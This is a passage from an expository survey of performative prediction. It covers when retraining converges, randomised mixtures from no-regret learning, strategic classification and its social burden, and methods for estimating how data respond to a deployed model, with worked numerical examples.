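- Models with similar predictions produce similar distributions, with s as the sensitivity.

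Here s is defined using the χ² divergence, which compares how often each case occurs under two distributions and becomes infinite if one contains cases that the other rules out. In the version by Khorsandi and colleagues, full retraining converges if √s·M/γ is below 1, and they prove that neither this limit nor the resulting speed can be improved. Averaging the last two datasets raises the limit to 2/√3, or about 1.155, if deployment does not change the frequency of each kind of case too much. They also report faster convergence in experiments on standard performative prediction benchmarks.

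The gain is modest, and there are proven limits on how much any weighting of past datasets can achieve. The theorem also applies only loosely to real networks. It requires the set of possible models to be convex, so that the average of any two models' predictions is also an allowed model's prediction. A network of fixed size does not generally have this property, and training rarely finds the exact best fit.

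### Retraining past the threshold

A penalty on large predictions can also make retraining converge when feedback is strong. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), the average outcome is a part that the model cannot influence plus b times the prediction. In the linear example, which is the simplest case, adding a penalty of λ times the squared prediction to squared loss means that retraining replaces θ with (a + bθ)/(1 + λ). It then converges exactly when |b| is below 1 + λ.

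With the penalty, retraining can settle on a forecast that doesn't match the outcome. With a = 1, b = −1.5 and λ = 1, the forecasts go 0, 0.5, 0.125, 0.406 and settle at 0.286, which is only half the outcome of 0.571. Hardt shows how to recover the true stable forecast from three successive models. Here the forecast changes by 0.5 and then by −0.375. The ratio of these changes is −0.75, and multiplying it by 1 + λ gives b = −1.5, from which the stable forecast of 0.4 follows. This works only if a and b stay the same from round to round.

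The bias may not matter for ranking. Hardt's example is a video platform that shows a video more prominently if it predicts a long watch time. The actual watch time is the video's quality plus b times the prediction. With b = 3, retraining without a penalty diverges, and the only stable model predicts minus one half of each video's quality, which ranks the best videos last. With a penalty of λ = 6, retraining settles on predicting one quarter of each video's quality. These predictions are far too low, but they rank the videos correctly. The result still holds if deployment changes how often each video appears, as long as none disappears, because the model can fit each video separately.

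Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that raising the penalty until retraining converges can destroy the equilibria worth finding. They prove that finding a stable model once ρ exceeds 1 is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Solutions to such problems always exist, but nobody knows an efficient general way to find them.

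Finding an answer accurate to within 0.001 on their measure is already hard when ρ is about 1.07, just above the threshold, even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model. The problem is hard when each parameter must stay within a range, as a probability must. Without limits on θ, it would be a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any method that works by refitting models needs exponentially many refits in the worst case.

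### Stability for a mixture of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid both the hardness and the missing stable models by letting the deployer pick a model at random from a mixture μ. Their definition of stability compares the mixture with each single model θ′ on the data that the mixture produces:

average over θ from μ of DPR(θ, θ) ≤ average over θ from μ of DPR(θ, θ′) + tolerance, for every θ′

This is weaker than the original definition. In the first section's road example, the service announces 0.49 or 0.51 at random, and the road is then full or empty, respectively. Neither forecast is close to stable alone, since 1 or 0 would have been exactly right. But the rival θ′ has to be a single forecast for both kinds of day, and the best one is one half, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture's loss is 0.2601, so it is stable to within about 0.01. Moving the two forecasts closer to one half makes this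 tolerance as small as one likes but never zero. Announcing exactly one half every day empties the road, and a forecast of 0 then has a loss 0.25 lower.

A mixture therefore removes the reason to retrain only if the deployer pools all the data and looks for a single replacement. A deployer who recorded each day's forecast would see that, for each forecast issued, a different one would have done better on those days, though acting on this would change the traffic again.

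The service must also make a single draw that applies to every driver. If it drew separately for each driver, about half of them would take the road, and a forecast of one half would be nearly right. The distribution map cannot represent that case because it describes what happens when everyone faces the same model.

Farina and Perdomo obtain such mixtures from online learning, in which a learner repeatedly chooses a model and then sees a loss function. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds T, even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the loss. People who respond to a deployed model can be treated as this opponent, so the guarantee holds however they react.

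If a deployer runs a no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then draws uniformly from the T models, the resulting mixture is stable to within the regret divided by T. The proof splits the mixture's average disadvantage against a rival into two parts. The first is the regret per round on the observed data. The second is the difference between the observed data and what each model produces on average. This difference has an expected value of zero because each observation is a fresh draw from the current model's distribution. The proof makes no assumption about the distribution map.

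Retraining on the latest data alone does not have this property. On the drivers' road it loses 1 every round, while a constant forecast of one half would lose 0.25. Training each new model on the whole history does, if the loss is strongly convex. Under squared loss the forecast is then the average of all outcomes so far. Starting from 0, the service announces

0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, ³⁄₇, …

From the third round on, every odd-numbered forecast is exactly one half, and the forecast in an even-numbered round t is below one half by 1/(2(t − 1)), which is 0.005 at round 100. The uniform mixture over the first 10 forecasts is stable to within 0.19, and the mixture over the first 100 is stable to within 0.025. Farina and Perdomo's general bound for whole-history retraining gives looser values of 0.33 and 0.056.

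The forecasts settle at one half, but after the first few rounds the road is empty one day and full the next, because a forecast of one half keeps every driver away and anything slightly lower attracts them all. One half is the optimal forecast here, but whole-history retraining can also lead to a poor model. In the previous section's example of a firm whose only stable model earns nothing, this method makes each new model three quarters of the average of all the earlier ones. The models still drift towards that worst model, but more slowly.

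The new result depends on the shape of the loss. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 0.25. Their guarantees therefore do not extend to neural networks whose loss is not convex in the weights.

That paper also counts how many models a deployer has to release, which may matter more than data or computing power. A social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen new models a year. The new procedure deploys a model, measures the slope of its loss on the resulting data, and discards the part of the parameter space that the slope rules out. Afterwards it calculates how to weight the deployed models. For d parameters it needs d·log(1/tolerance) deployments, up to smaller factors, while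 the online-learning method needs a number that grows as a power of 1/tolerance. No method can do much better than the new procedure in the worst case when the tolerance is at most 1/d.

Even so, 100 parameters and a tolerance of 0.001 would require about 700 deployments, ignoring constants. At 36 deployments a year, that would take nearly twenty years. A deployer who knows ρ is 0.5 could get 100 times closer to the stable model in 7 rounds of ordinary retraining, if each round had enough data.

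When reactions are weak enough that ρ is at most 1, and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, averaging the models in the mixture that this procedure returns gives a single model that is stable in the original sense. This holds even at ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining can cycle. It fails for the drivers' road, whose sensitivity is infinite. There, the average of 0.49 and 0.51 is 0.5, and announcing 0.5 every day is not stable.

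Randomising also helps when several deployers influence the same people. According to the first of the two papers, an earlier theorem guaranteed convergence for such a group if the squares of their ρ values added up to less than 1. Four navigation apps with ρ = 0.5 each do not meet this condition. But if every app runs a no-regret algorithm, a uniform draw from their joint history is stable for each of them, however many apps there are.

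### When the model influences only part of the data

All of these retraining results except Hardt's and the no-regret ones hold the distribution map fixed, while a bank's borrowers also react to recessions. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model both influences at once:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

Here Pₜ is a distribution that the model cannot affect and that may change over time, and αₜ is its share of the data in round t. The stable model now changes whenever Pₜ or αₜ does. Lee and Zrnic prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − αₜ)εβ/γ. Retraining can therefore keep up with the moving target as long as

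ε < γ / ((1 − α_min) β)

where α_min is the smallest share over all rounds. If at least half of the data never depend on the model, the limit on ε doubles. In the linear example with b = −1.5, mixing in an equal share of outside data changes the multiplier from −1.5 to −0.75, and retraining converges.

A larger outside share makes retraining steadier but can also make the stable model move faster. If the stable model moves by up to v each round and ρ now stands for the largest multiplier, the retrained model ends up at most about v/(1 − ρ) behind it. With a multiplier of 0.75 and a drift of 0.01 per round, the lag is at most about 0.04. Lee and Zrnic bound the total extra loss, compared with always deploying the current stable model, by a constant times the initial distance from the stable model plus the total distance that the stable model travels. If the outside data fluctuate sharply,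 that total is large, and each retrained model is fitted to data from conditions that have since changed.

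## What happens when people adapt to a classifier on purpose?

The convergence results above take the distribution map as given. Strategic classification derives it by assuming that people change their features, which takes money or effort, to get a better decision. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* distinguishes this from the other way a bank's lending model changes its own data, which is that high interest rates cause defaults. The bank might solve that problem by making its predictions depend on the rate. Customers who rearrange their payments to look creditworthy are harder to deal with, because they break the correlations the model learned from old records.

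### The institution moves first

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that pupils do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could use the number of books at home to choose its pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The paper models the problem as a game:

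1. The institution publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features.
2. Each person sees the rule and may change their features from x to x′, which costs c(x, x′).
3. The institution applies the rule to the new features. It wants to accept exactly the people who were qualified to begin with.

A person's best response is the x′ that maximizes the value of the resulting decision minus the cost c(x, x′). People don't change if the rule already accepts them, or if the cost of getting accepted exceeds the value of acceptance.

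Perdomo and colleagues turn this game into a distribution map. They start with the population's features and outcomes before any deployment, replace each person's features with that person's best response to model θ, and keep the outcomes unchanged. The resulting distribution is D(θ).

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the first player chooses the strategy that works best once the second has responded to it. For the institution, that strategy is the θ with the lowest loss on D(θ), which is by definition a performatively optimal model. Anagnostides and colleagues add that a performatively stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is the best reply to the other's current choice.

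### A threshold that creeps upwards

Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and those at 0.5 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to everyone, and raising one's score costs 5 per unit, so nobody will raise theirs by more than 0.2. Anyone less than 0.2 below the acceptance threshold moves exactly to it, since going further costs more and gains nothing, but their qualifications do not change.

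With the threshold at 0.5, applicants whose original scores lie between 0.3 and 0.5 all raise their scores to 0.5, and the institution wrongly accepts 20% of the population. It then retrains on the resulting data, trying thresholds in steps of 0.01 and keeping the current one unless another does strictly better. On this data, a threshold of 0.51 would reject all the unqualified applicants at 0.5 and wrongly reject only the 1% of applicants between 0.50 and 0.51, so the institution expects an error of 1%. But once it deploys the new threshold, everyone with an original score between 0.31 and 0.51 moves to 0.51, and the error is 19%.

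Each further round works the same way and lowers the error by one point, while the crowd at the threshold contains more and more qualified people. At 0.6, half of the crowd is qualified, so rejecting it would cause as many errors as accepting it, plus a further 1% from the applicants just above. Retraining therefore stops there after ten rounds, with an error of 10%.

An institution that anticipates how applicants will respond sets the threshold at 0.7. Only applicants who started at 0.5 or above can reach it, so the institution accepts exactly the qualified half of the population and makes no errors. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium and the performative optimum.

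The optimum is also stable, because the classifier makes no errors there and retraining leaves the threshold unchanged. Every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 is stable, and retraining from below stops at the first one it reaches. If the institution overshoots to 0.75, the threshold is too far away for qualified applicants between 0.50 and 0.55 to move, so they appear in the data at their original scores. The best fit to those data is 0.5, so retraining returns the threshold to 0.5, and it starts rising again.

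In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove a general version of this pattern. They assume that a score is a person's probability of being qualified, that every probability from 0 to 1 occurs, and that costs vary continuously. The Nash thresholds then form an interval whose upper end is the Stackelberg threshold.

This can happen even when the reaction is weak. In the example, raising the threshold by a small amount moves the distribution by at most 0.4 times that amount, so the sensitivity is 0.4. The convergence theorem from the previous section still does not apply, because an error count is neither smooth nor strongly convex. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) reports that, in the settings that motivate strategic classification, finding a smooth loss for the institution is often infeasible once the loss includes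 people's best responses.

### When is the best rule easy to find?

In the example, the institution reaches the optimum by raising the threshold as far as people can afford to move. Hardt and colleagues show that a similar method works for a class of costs they call separable. In the simplest case, each state has a price, and moving to a new state costs the difference in price, or nothing if the new state is cheaper. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books.

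With such costs, anyone who finds some accepted state worth reaching can be accepted by moving to the least costly one. The institution can therefore consider only rules that accept every state whose cost is above some threshold. It uses labelled examples to count the errors each threshold would leave after everyone had responded, and picks the threshold with the fewest. Given enough examples, the error comes as close as desired to the lowest achievable. This holds even if the true boundary between qualified and unqualified people is too complicated to learn efficiently, because once people respond, any rule has the same effect as one of these threshold rules.

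For general costs, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses a population in which acceptance is worth 2 and moving to another state costs either 1.5 or 2.5, so people move only when the cost is 1.5. Accepting a state lets in everyone who can reach it at that cost, and choosing the best set of states to accept amounts to solving a logic puzzle that is known to be hard.

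When a problem is NP-hard, practitioners often settle for a local optimum, which here means a rule that can't be improved by changing any one decision. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding even a local optimum is PLS-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it, just as nobody knows one for finding stable models under strong feedback.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 user-written tips from Apontador, a Brazilian service for reviewing places. Half of the tips were spam. They assigned a cost to changing each of 15 features. For example, a spammer who removes a link loses income, while adding words takes almost no effort. They then simulated how spammers would respond and compared the method with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming. Their method was more accurate, even when there was little gaming and when they deliberately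 gave it the wrong costs. These results rely on simulated gaming and on cost figures that they call "rather arbitrary".

*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024) points out that most research in the field assumes the institution knows exactly how people would respond to any rule, usually because it knows their costs. In the threshold example, suppose the institution believes that moving costs 5 per unit and sets the threshold at 0.7, but the true cost is 10. Applicants will then move at most 0.1, so the institution turns away all the qualified people between 0.5 and 0.6, an error of 10%. Retraining from 0.5, which needs no knowledge of costs, would have stopped at 0.55 with an error of 5%.

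### Who pays for the accuracy?

At the institution's perfect threshold of 0.7, every qualified applicant between 0.5 and 0.7 must bear a cost to be accepted. For someone at 0.51, that cost is 0.95 for a decision worth 1. Milli and colleagues call the average cost that a qualified person must bear to be accepted the social burden. Here it equals 5(t − 0.5)² for a threshold t between 0.5 and 0.7.

| Threshold | Wrongly accepted | Qualified applicants who must pay | Social burden |
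|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% of population | none | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% of population | 1 in 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | none | 2 in 5 | 0.20 |

At each of these thresholds, 20% of the population moves, at an average cost of 0.5 each. Raising the threshold shifts this cost from unqualified people to qualified ones without reducing the total.

Milli and colleagues prove that the conflict is general when it takes more effort to reach states that make a good outcome more likely and no effort to move to worse ones. If a rule is more accurate on people who adapt than the best rule for people who don't, it also imposes a higher social burden. The Stackelberg threshold has the highest burden of any threshold worth considering, because raising the threshold further increases the burden and lowers accuracy.

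They therefore recommend weighing error against burden and often choosing a threshold in between. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 removes ten points of error and adds 0.05 to the burden, while raising it again to 0.7 removes another ten points and adds a further 0.15. They illustrate the trade-off with an aid organisation that uses a classifier after a natural disaster. People in need qualify for aid but may find it very hard to prove their need, while false claims use up scarce supplies.

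The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose a second group has the same scores, but raising them costs its members 10 per unit instead of 5. At a threshold of 0.7, its social burden is 0.4, against 0.2 for the first group, and for a fifth of its qualified members the cost of reaching the threshold exceeds the benefit of being accepted. At 0.6, the gap between the groups is only 0.05. Milli and colleagues prove that this gap never shrinks as the threshold rises if one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. Under a further condition on costs, the gap also grows as the threshold rises if qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores.

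One example of unequal costs is a policy at some universities that stopped the tenure clock for a year for new parents of either sex. It widened the gap in tenure rates between men and women, possibly because men got more research done during that year.

To check the second condition, they used 301,536 US credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Under an assumed cost for each point a borrower gains, the gap in burden widened as the lending threshold rose, and it widened faster when points cost more. Only the difference in scores was observed, since the costs and burdens come from the model.

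### Retraining in a simulated credit market

Perdomo and colleagues tested repeated retraining on a credit-scoring problem with simulated responses from applicants. The starting population was 18,357 real records from a public data set, chosen so that about 45% of the borrowers had defaulted. Applicants could change 3 of the 10 features: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. The lender fitted a logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability of default. As is usual in this field, the responses changed applicants' features but not whether they defaulted.

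Applicants wanted a lower weighted sum θ·x and paid a cost of (1/2ε) times the squared distance moved. The best response balances the two. Moving a feature down by one more unit gains its weight θ and costs the distance already moved divided by ε, so applicants stop when the distance equals ε times the weight:

x′ = x − εθ, for the three features that can change

A larger ε makes features easier to change, so applicants change them more. The sensitivity of the distribution map is at most ε. The features were scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, so with ε = 1 and a weight of 0.5 on a feature, every applicant shifts that feature by half a standard deviation.

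As described in the previous section, retraining settled quickly at small ε but not at large ε. In a version with only two features, both of which people could change, retraining ended close to the performative optimum at a small ε and oscillated at a large ε.

Only the smallest value tested, ε = 0.01, met the convergence theorem's condition that ε be below γ/β. Here γ was 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the limit was at most 0.027. At that limit, a weight of 0.5 would move a feature by little more than 1% of its standard deviation. Retraining also converged at small values above the limit. Repeated gradient descent converged for small ε too, although none of the values tested met its stricter condition. In this simulation, both conditions were far stricter than necessary.

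The simulated responses were also unusually uniform. Every applicant moved by the same amount in the same direction, whether they were close to getting a loan or had no chance of one, so a given model ranks them exactly as it did before they moved. But in the threshold example, only people within reach of acceptance respond, and qualified and unqualified applicants end up with identical scores. The simulation provides little evidence about retraining in that harder case.

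### What if people do not respond perfectly?

The best-response model assumes that people know the rule, know their costs and calculate correctly. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who swapped tips in private chat groups about how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Because knowledge of a rule spreads gradually, Milli and colleagues suggest raising the threshold gradually, starting at the level that works best when people don't respond and moving towards the Stackelberg level.

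Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, criticize the theory more broadly. Its assumption that people are perfectly rational and informed implies abrupt jumps in the data that are often absent in reality. In the threshold example, a fifth of the population has exactly the same score and nobody scores just below it. The paper also argues that the theory's conclusions are brittle, because stable models may not exist if any fraction of people doesn't respond strategically.

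The threshold example supports this. Suppose one applicant in ten never changes their score. If the threshold is above 0.5, the institution can see that some of these people are qualified but score below it. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would accept them without admitting anyone new from the crowd at the threshold, whom the institution already accepts. So no threshold above 0.5 is stable, and 0.5 isn't stable either, because an unqualified crowd gathers there.

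Retraining now raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.59, drops it back to 0.50 and repeats this forever, with an error that varies between 18% and about 11%. Any share of people who don't respond, however small, rules out every stable threshold. The optimal threshold is still 0.7, with an error of 2%, all of it from qualified people who did not respond.

Jagadeesan and colleagues instead propose modeling responses as noisy, so that the crowd at the threshold spreads out. In their analysis, this makes conclusions about stable models more robust and lowers the social burden of the optimal rule.

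Podimata notes that applicants also seldom know the exact rule, and that researchers have proposed several models of partial knowledge without agreeing on one. Institutions often cite gaming as a reason for keeping their rules secret. In the threshold example, if no applicant knew that scores mattered, none would try to raise theirs, and a threshold of 0.5 would make no errors and impose no burden. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is unreliable because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. The law may also require disclosure. Hardt and colleagues' method aims for a rule that performs well even when everyone knows it.

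### Gaming or getting better?

In the cases discussed so far, people change their features without changing their qualifications. Podimata contrasts a student who switches schools to get a higher class rank with one who spends more time studying. Both raise their chances of admission, but only the second becomes a better candidate.

Research on this distinction divides features into causal ones, which affect the outcome if a person changes them, and proxies, which only correlate with it. In Podimata's example, opening more credit cards may raise a credit score without making the borrower more creditworthy. Because changing causal features can change outcomes, the distribution map has to describe changes in outcomes as well as in features, and the institution may want to encourage some responses instead of suppressing them all.

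Suppose that in the threshold example people raise their scores by studying and actually become qualified when they reach 0.5. With the threshold at 0.5, applicants with scores from 0.3 to 0.5 study until they reach it. The threshold is stable, the institution makes no errors, and the share of qualified people rises from 50% to 70%.

An institution that mistook studying for gaming would set its threshold at 0.7. Applicants between 0.3 and 0.5 could not reach that threshold, so they would have no reason to study, and the qualified share would stay at 50%. Those between 0.5 and 0.7 would study just to be accepted, although they were already qualified. The institution would still make no errors, so the loss would not show up in its accuracy.

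The institution cannot tell from applicants' scores whether they gamed the classifier or studied. With the threshold at 0.5, both produce the same cluster of scores at 0.5 and the same gap below it. The difference appears only in the outcomes of accepted applicants. A lender can observe these by waiting for repayments, but it will not see how rejected applicants would have done. Anticipating people's responses therefore requires knowing both how they will change their features and how those changes will affect the outcome.

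### Who moves first when the institution keeps retraining?

In the Stackelberg model, the institution announces a rule and waits while everyone adapts. But suppose the institution retrains every day and people need months to change. When it raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51, the unqualified people clustered at 0.50 are still there, so the error is 1%, as its data predicted. People who worked to reach 0.50 gain nothing from it. The error rises to 19% only after people adapt again. Until then, the institution is responding to what people have already done, which makes it the follower and them the leaders.

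The speed at which each side adapts therefore matters as much as the assumed order of moves. Anagnostides and colleagues credit Zrnic and colleagues (2021) with showing that learning can become more stable when the model and the population change at clearly different speeds. In the threshold example, a fast institution avoids most of the damage from gaming, but it does so by repeatedly changing the rule after people have adapted to it.

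An institution that learns over many rounds also needs a benchmark for its losses. The regret in the previous section compares them with the losses of the best single model on the data that arrived. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) uses a stricter measure, Stackelberg regret, which compares them with the losses the best single rule would have had if people had responded to that rule instead.

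The two measures disagree at the threshold of 0.6, where retraining stopped. On the data that this threshold produces, no other threshold has an error below 10%, so the ordinary regret stays at zero however long the institution keeps it. The Stackelberg regret grows by 10% of the population every round, because a threshold of 0.7 would have made no errors once applicants had responded to it. If the applicants in each round come from a fixed population, an institution whose average Stackelberg regret falls to zero approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium. To get there, it has to learn how people would respond to thresholds it has not yet tried.

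## Can a designer learn how the world will respond?

An institution that wants the performatively optimal model has to predict how people would respond to models it has never used, but its records come only from the models it has used.

### What past data reveal

Suppose the bank in the coin example has always used θ = 0.2, and 74% of its applicants with X = +1 repay. Under the coin's formula, this means that μ + 0.2ε = 0.24. Many pairs of μ and ε satisfy that equation, and each implies a different optimal model:

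| Feedback ε | Real link μ | Optimal model μ/(1 − 2ε) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

All four rows fit the bank's records equally well, and more records of the same kind would not distinguish between them. The bank lacks a way to work out what the data would look like under a different θ, which *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (introduced earlier) calls counterfactual extrapolation.

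The bank can estimate ε from a second past deployment. If 70% of these applicants repaid when the bank used θ = 0, then raising θ by 0.2 raised repayment by 4 points, so ε is 0.2. This inference assumes that repayment changes linearly with θ and that nothing else changed between the two periods. If a mild recession had lowered repayment by one point, the bank would have seen 73% instead of 74% and concluded that ε was 0.15.

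The bank could avoid the second problem by using both models at once and assigning applicants to them at random. A recession would then affect both groups alike, and the difference between them would come from the models. This requires each applicant to respond only to their own prediction. It fails for drivers who share a road, because the forecast given to one group changes the traffic for the other. Most of the theory excludes this option. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) assumes that everyone faces the same model in each round, so testing two models takes two deployments.

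Knowing how people behave can replace some of the data, as knowing the cost of raising a score did in the threshold example. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that a deployer who can simulate the response in detail can train a nearly optimal model without real-world trials. But the knowledge has to be correct, as the case of misjudged costs showed.

Even with the right formula, the bank can estimate ε precisely only if its deployments differ enough. If 1,000 applicants with X = +1 apply under each model, comparing θ = 0 with θ = 0.2 gives a standard error of about 0.1, which is half of ε. Comparing θ = 0 with θ = 0.5 cuts the standard error to about 0.04, but it also moves the repayment rate by 10 points instead of 4.

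### The term that retraining omits

The gradient of a function gives its slope in each parameter, and training usually means following it downhill. The gradient of performative risk has two parts:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)]

Both averages, written E, are taken over cases z drawn from D(θ), and p_θ(z) is the probability (or density) of z under D(θ). The first term measures how the loss changes when the predictions change and the data stay the same. The second, the response term, measures how the loss changes because the data change, weighting each case's loss by how much more or less common that case becomes as θ changes. Repeated gradient descent follows only the first term, and full retraining stops where that term is zero.

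For the coin, the first term is −2μ + 2(1 − ε)θ and the response term is −2εθ. The response term follows from how applicants react to a change in θ. Among those with X = +1, raising θ by a small amount h turns a fraction εh from defaulters into repayers. The loss is (½ − θ)² on a repayer and (½ + θ)² on a defaulter, so each conversion lowers the loss by 2θ. The case X = −1 gives the same result by symmetry.

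With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable model is θ = 0.25. There the first term is zero and the response term is −0.1, so retraining leaves θ unchanged, although raising it would lower the risk. At the optimal model, θ = 0.333, the terms are +0.133 and −0.133, so they cancel.

The response term contains ε, which the current model's data do not reveal. Every route to the optimum therefore needs some substitute for ε.

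### When does going downhill lead to the optimum?

If performative risk is convex, a search that keeps lowering it cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one. As an earlier section explained, Miller and colleagues prove convexity when ε is below γ/(2β) and the distribution map meets a further condition. Any yes-or-no outcome whose probability changes linearly with θ meets that condition, whatever the loss. The coin is such an outcome, and its performative risk is convex as long as ε is at most 0.5.

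Performative risk can stay convex even when feedback is strong. In another example by Miller and colleagues, a forecast of a large election margin discourages people from voting, which shifts the actual margin by an amount linear in θ. With squared loss, the performative risk is convex however strong this effect is. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* proves a similar result for classification. It requires that deploying a more accurate model makes classification harder, but it places no condition on the strength of the response.

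These conditions restrict a distribution map that the designer does not know, so the designer usually has to assume them. If they hold, general derivative-free methods can find the optimum. These methods deploy slightly altered copies of the current model, measure their losses and estimate the slope from the differences. The designer does not need to know how people respond, but Miller and colleagues report that the number of samples grows as d²/Δ², where d is the number of parameters and Δ is how far above the lowest performative risk the result may be.

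### Estimating the response from recent deployments

Izzo, Ying and Zou's method, performative gradient descent, estimates the response term from recent deployments. The designer must know the general form of the data distribution, for example that it is a bell curve with a fixed spread, but doesn't need to know how its average depends on θ. After each deployment, the designer estimates that average from the new data, then compares several deployments to estimate how fast it changes with θ. This rate goes into the response term. The comparison needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so the first few updates use ordinary repeated gradient descent.

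The coin has one parameter, so two deployments are enough to learn how it responds. Suppose the bank starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.5. At that step size, gradient descent on this loss is the same as full retraining. The first update gives θ = 0.2, and the repayment rate for X = +1 rises from 70% to 74%. The bank infers that the rate moves by 0.2 per unit of θ and adds the response term to its gradient from then on. The next models are 0.28, 0.312 and 0.325, which approach the optimum of 0.333 instead of the stable model at 0.25.

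The convergence theorem in the main text covers a bell curve whose average depends on a single parameter. It assumes that the performative risk is convex and that the loss and the gradients are bounded. The theorem also shows that the step size needs care, because long steps miss the curvature in the response and short steps make deployments differ too little to distinguish the change from estimation error. If each estimate of the average can be wrong by δ, progress stops after a number of updates proportional to δ^(−4/5), which is about 40 for δ = 0.01, ignoring constants.

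Izzo and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. In one test, a seller set prices for five goods, and demand for each fell as its price rose. Full retraining treated demand as fixed, so it kept every price at the allowed maximum of 5 and earned less than it could have. The new method first followed repeated gradient descent, then reversed direction and reached the best prices. Compared with repeated gradient descent, it lowered performative risk by roughly 9% in a simulated spam filter and to less than a tenth in a linear regression. The responses in these tests were smooth, and the designer knew the form of the distribution, so the tests do not show how well the method works when the designer assumes the wrong form.

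*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* calls full knowledge of that form unrealistic and instead requires only a formula for how deployment moves each data point. The response term is then the average of a product: the slope of the loss with respect to the data, times the rate at which the data move as the model changes. In an example with ten-dimensional, normally distributed data, the earlier estimate has at least 42 times the variance of this one, and at least 6 times after the best standard correction. The designer still has to find out how far deployment moves each point.

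Both approaches also assume that people have finished responding before the designer measures the data. If they respond slowly, two successive measurements understate the effect. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) adapts the method to populations whose data also depend on their previous state.

### Ruling out models without deploying them

A designer who can't write down a formula for the response may still be able to put an upper bound on its strength. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner use such a bound in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022). They treat the search for a good model as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler learns only the payout of the machine just played, but a designer can also use the data from one deployed model to calculate how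 every other model would have scored on those data.

If the sensitivity is at most ε, the performative risk of θ cannot be lower than its risk on the data from φ minus the most that the resulting shift could save:

DPR(φ, θ) − L_z ε ‖θ − φ‖

Suppose the bank knows that ε is at most 0.2 and considers models from 0 to 0.5, for which L_z is at most 1. It deploys θ = 0.25 and measures a risk of 0.1875. Ignoring sampling error, the formula implies that every model below 0.05 or above 0.45 must have a higher risk, so the bank does not need to try them. If it then deploys θ = 0.35, which has a risk of 0.1835, only models from 0.07 to 0.23 and from 0.27 to 0.39 remain, so the stable model is ruled out too.

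This kind of search needs no convexity, and its regret depends mainly on how complicated the distribution map is. But it slows down sharply as parameters are added. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) gives its excess risk after n deployments as roughly n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of parameters.

### Can a wrong model of the response still help?

The designer can search much faster by fitting a formula for the response and then optimising against it on a computer. Miller and colleagues do this in two stages for responses that shift the data linearly. The designer first deploys random models to estimate the size of the shift, then repeatedly deploys a model with all parameters at zero to collect data free of the model's influence. In the credit simulation from the previous section, this method converged after a few thousand samples, while derivative-free search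 had not fully converged after a million. However, the simulated applicants responded linearly, exactly as the method assumes.

Control engineers call this approach certainty equivalence, since it treats the estimate as if it were the truth. Lin and Zrnic ask what happens when the formula is wrong, as formulas for human behaviour usually are. They prove that

excess risk ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

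The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk under the best-fitting version of the formula. More data does not reduce it. The statistical error comes from fitting the formula to limited data and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of n. The factor of 2 arises because the errors can make the chosen model look better than it is and the true optimum look worse.

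Their own example is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², where θ is the forecast probability of heads. The designer wrongly assumes a straight line, 0.5 + βθ, and fits β to forecasts drawn evenly between 0 and 1. With μ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the fitted β approaches 0.275:

| Forecast | θ | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Performatively stable | 0.683 | 0.216 |
| Optimal under the wrong formula | 0.806 | 0.205 |
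| Performatively optimal | 1.000 | 0.200 |

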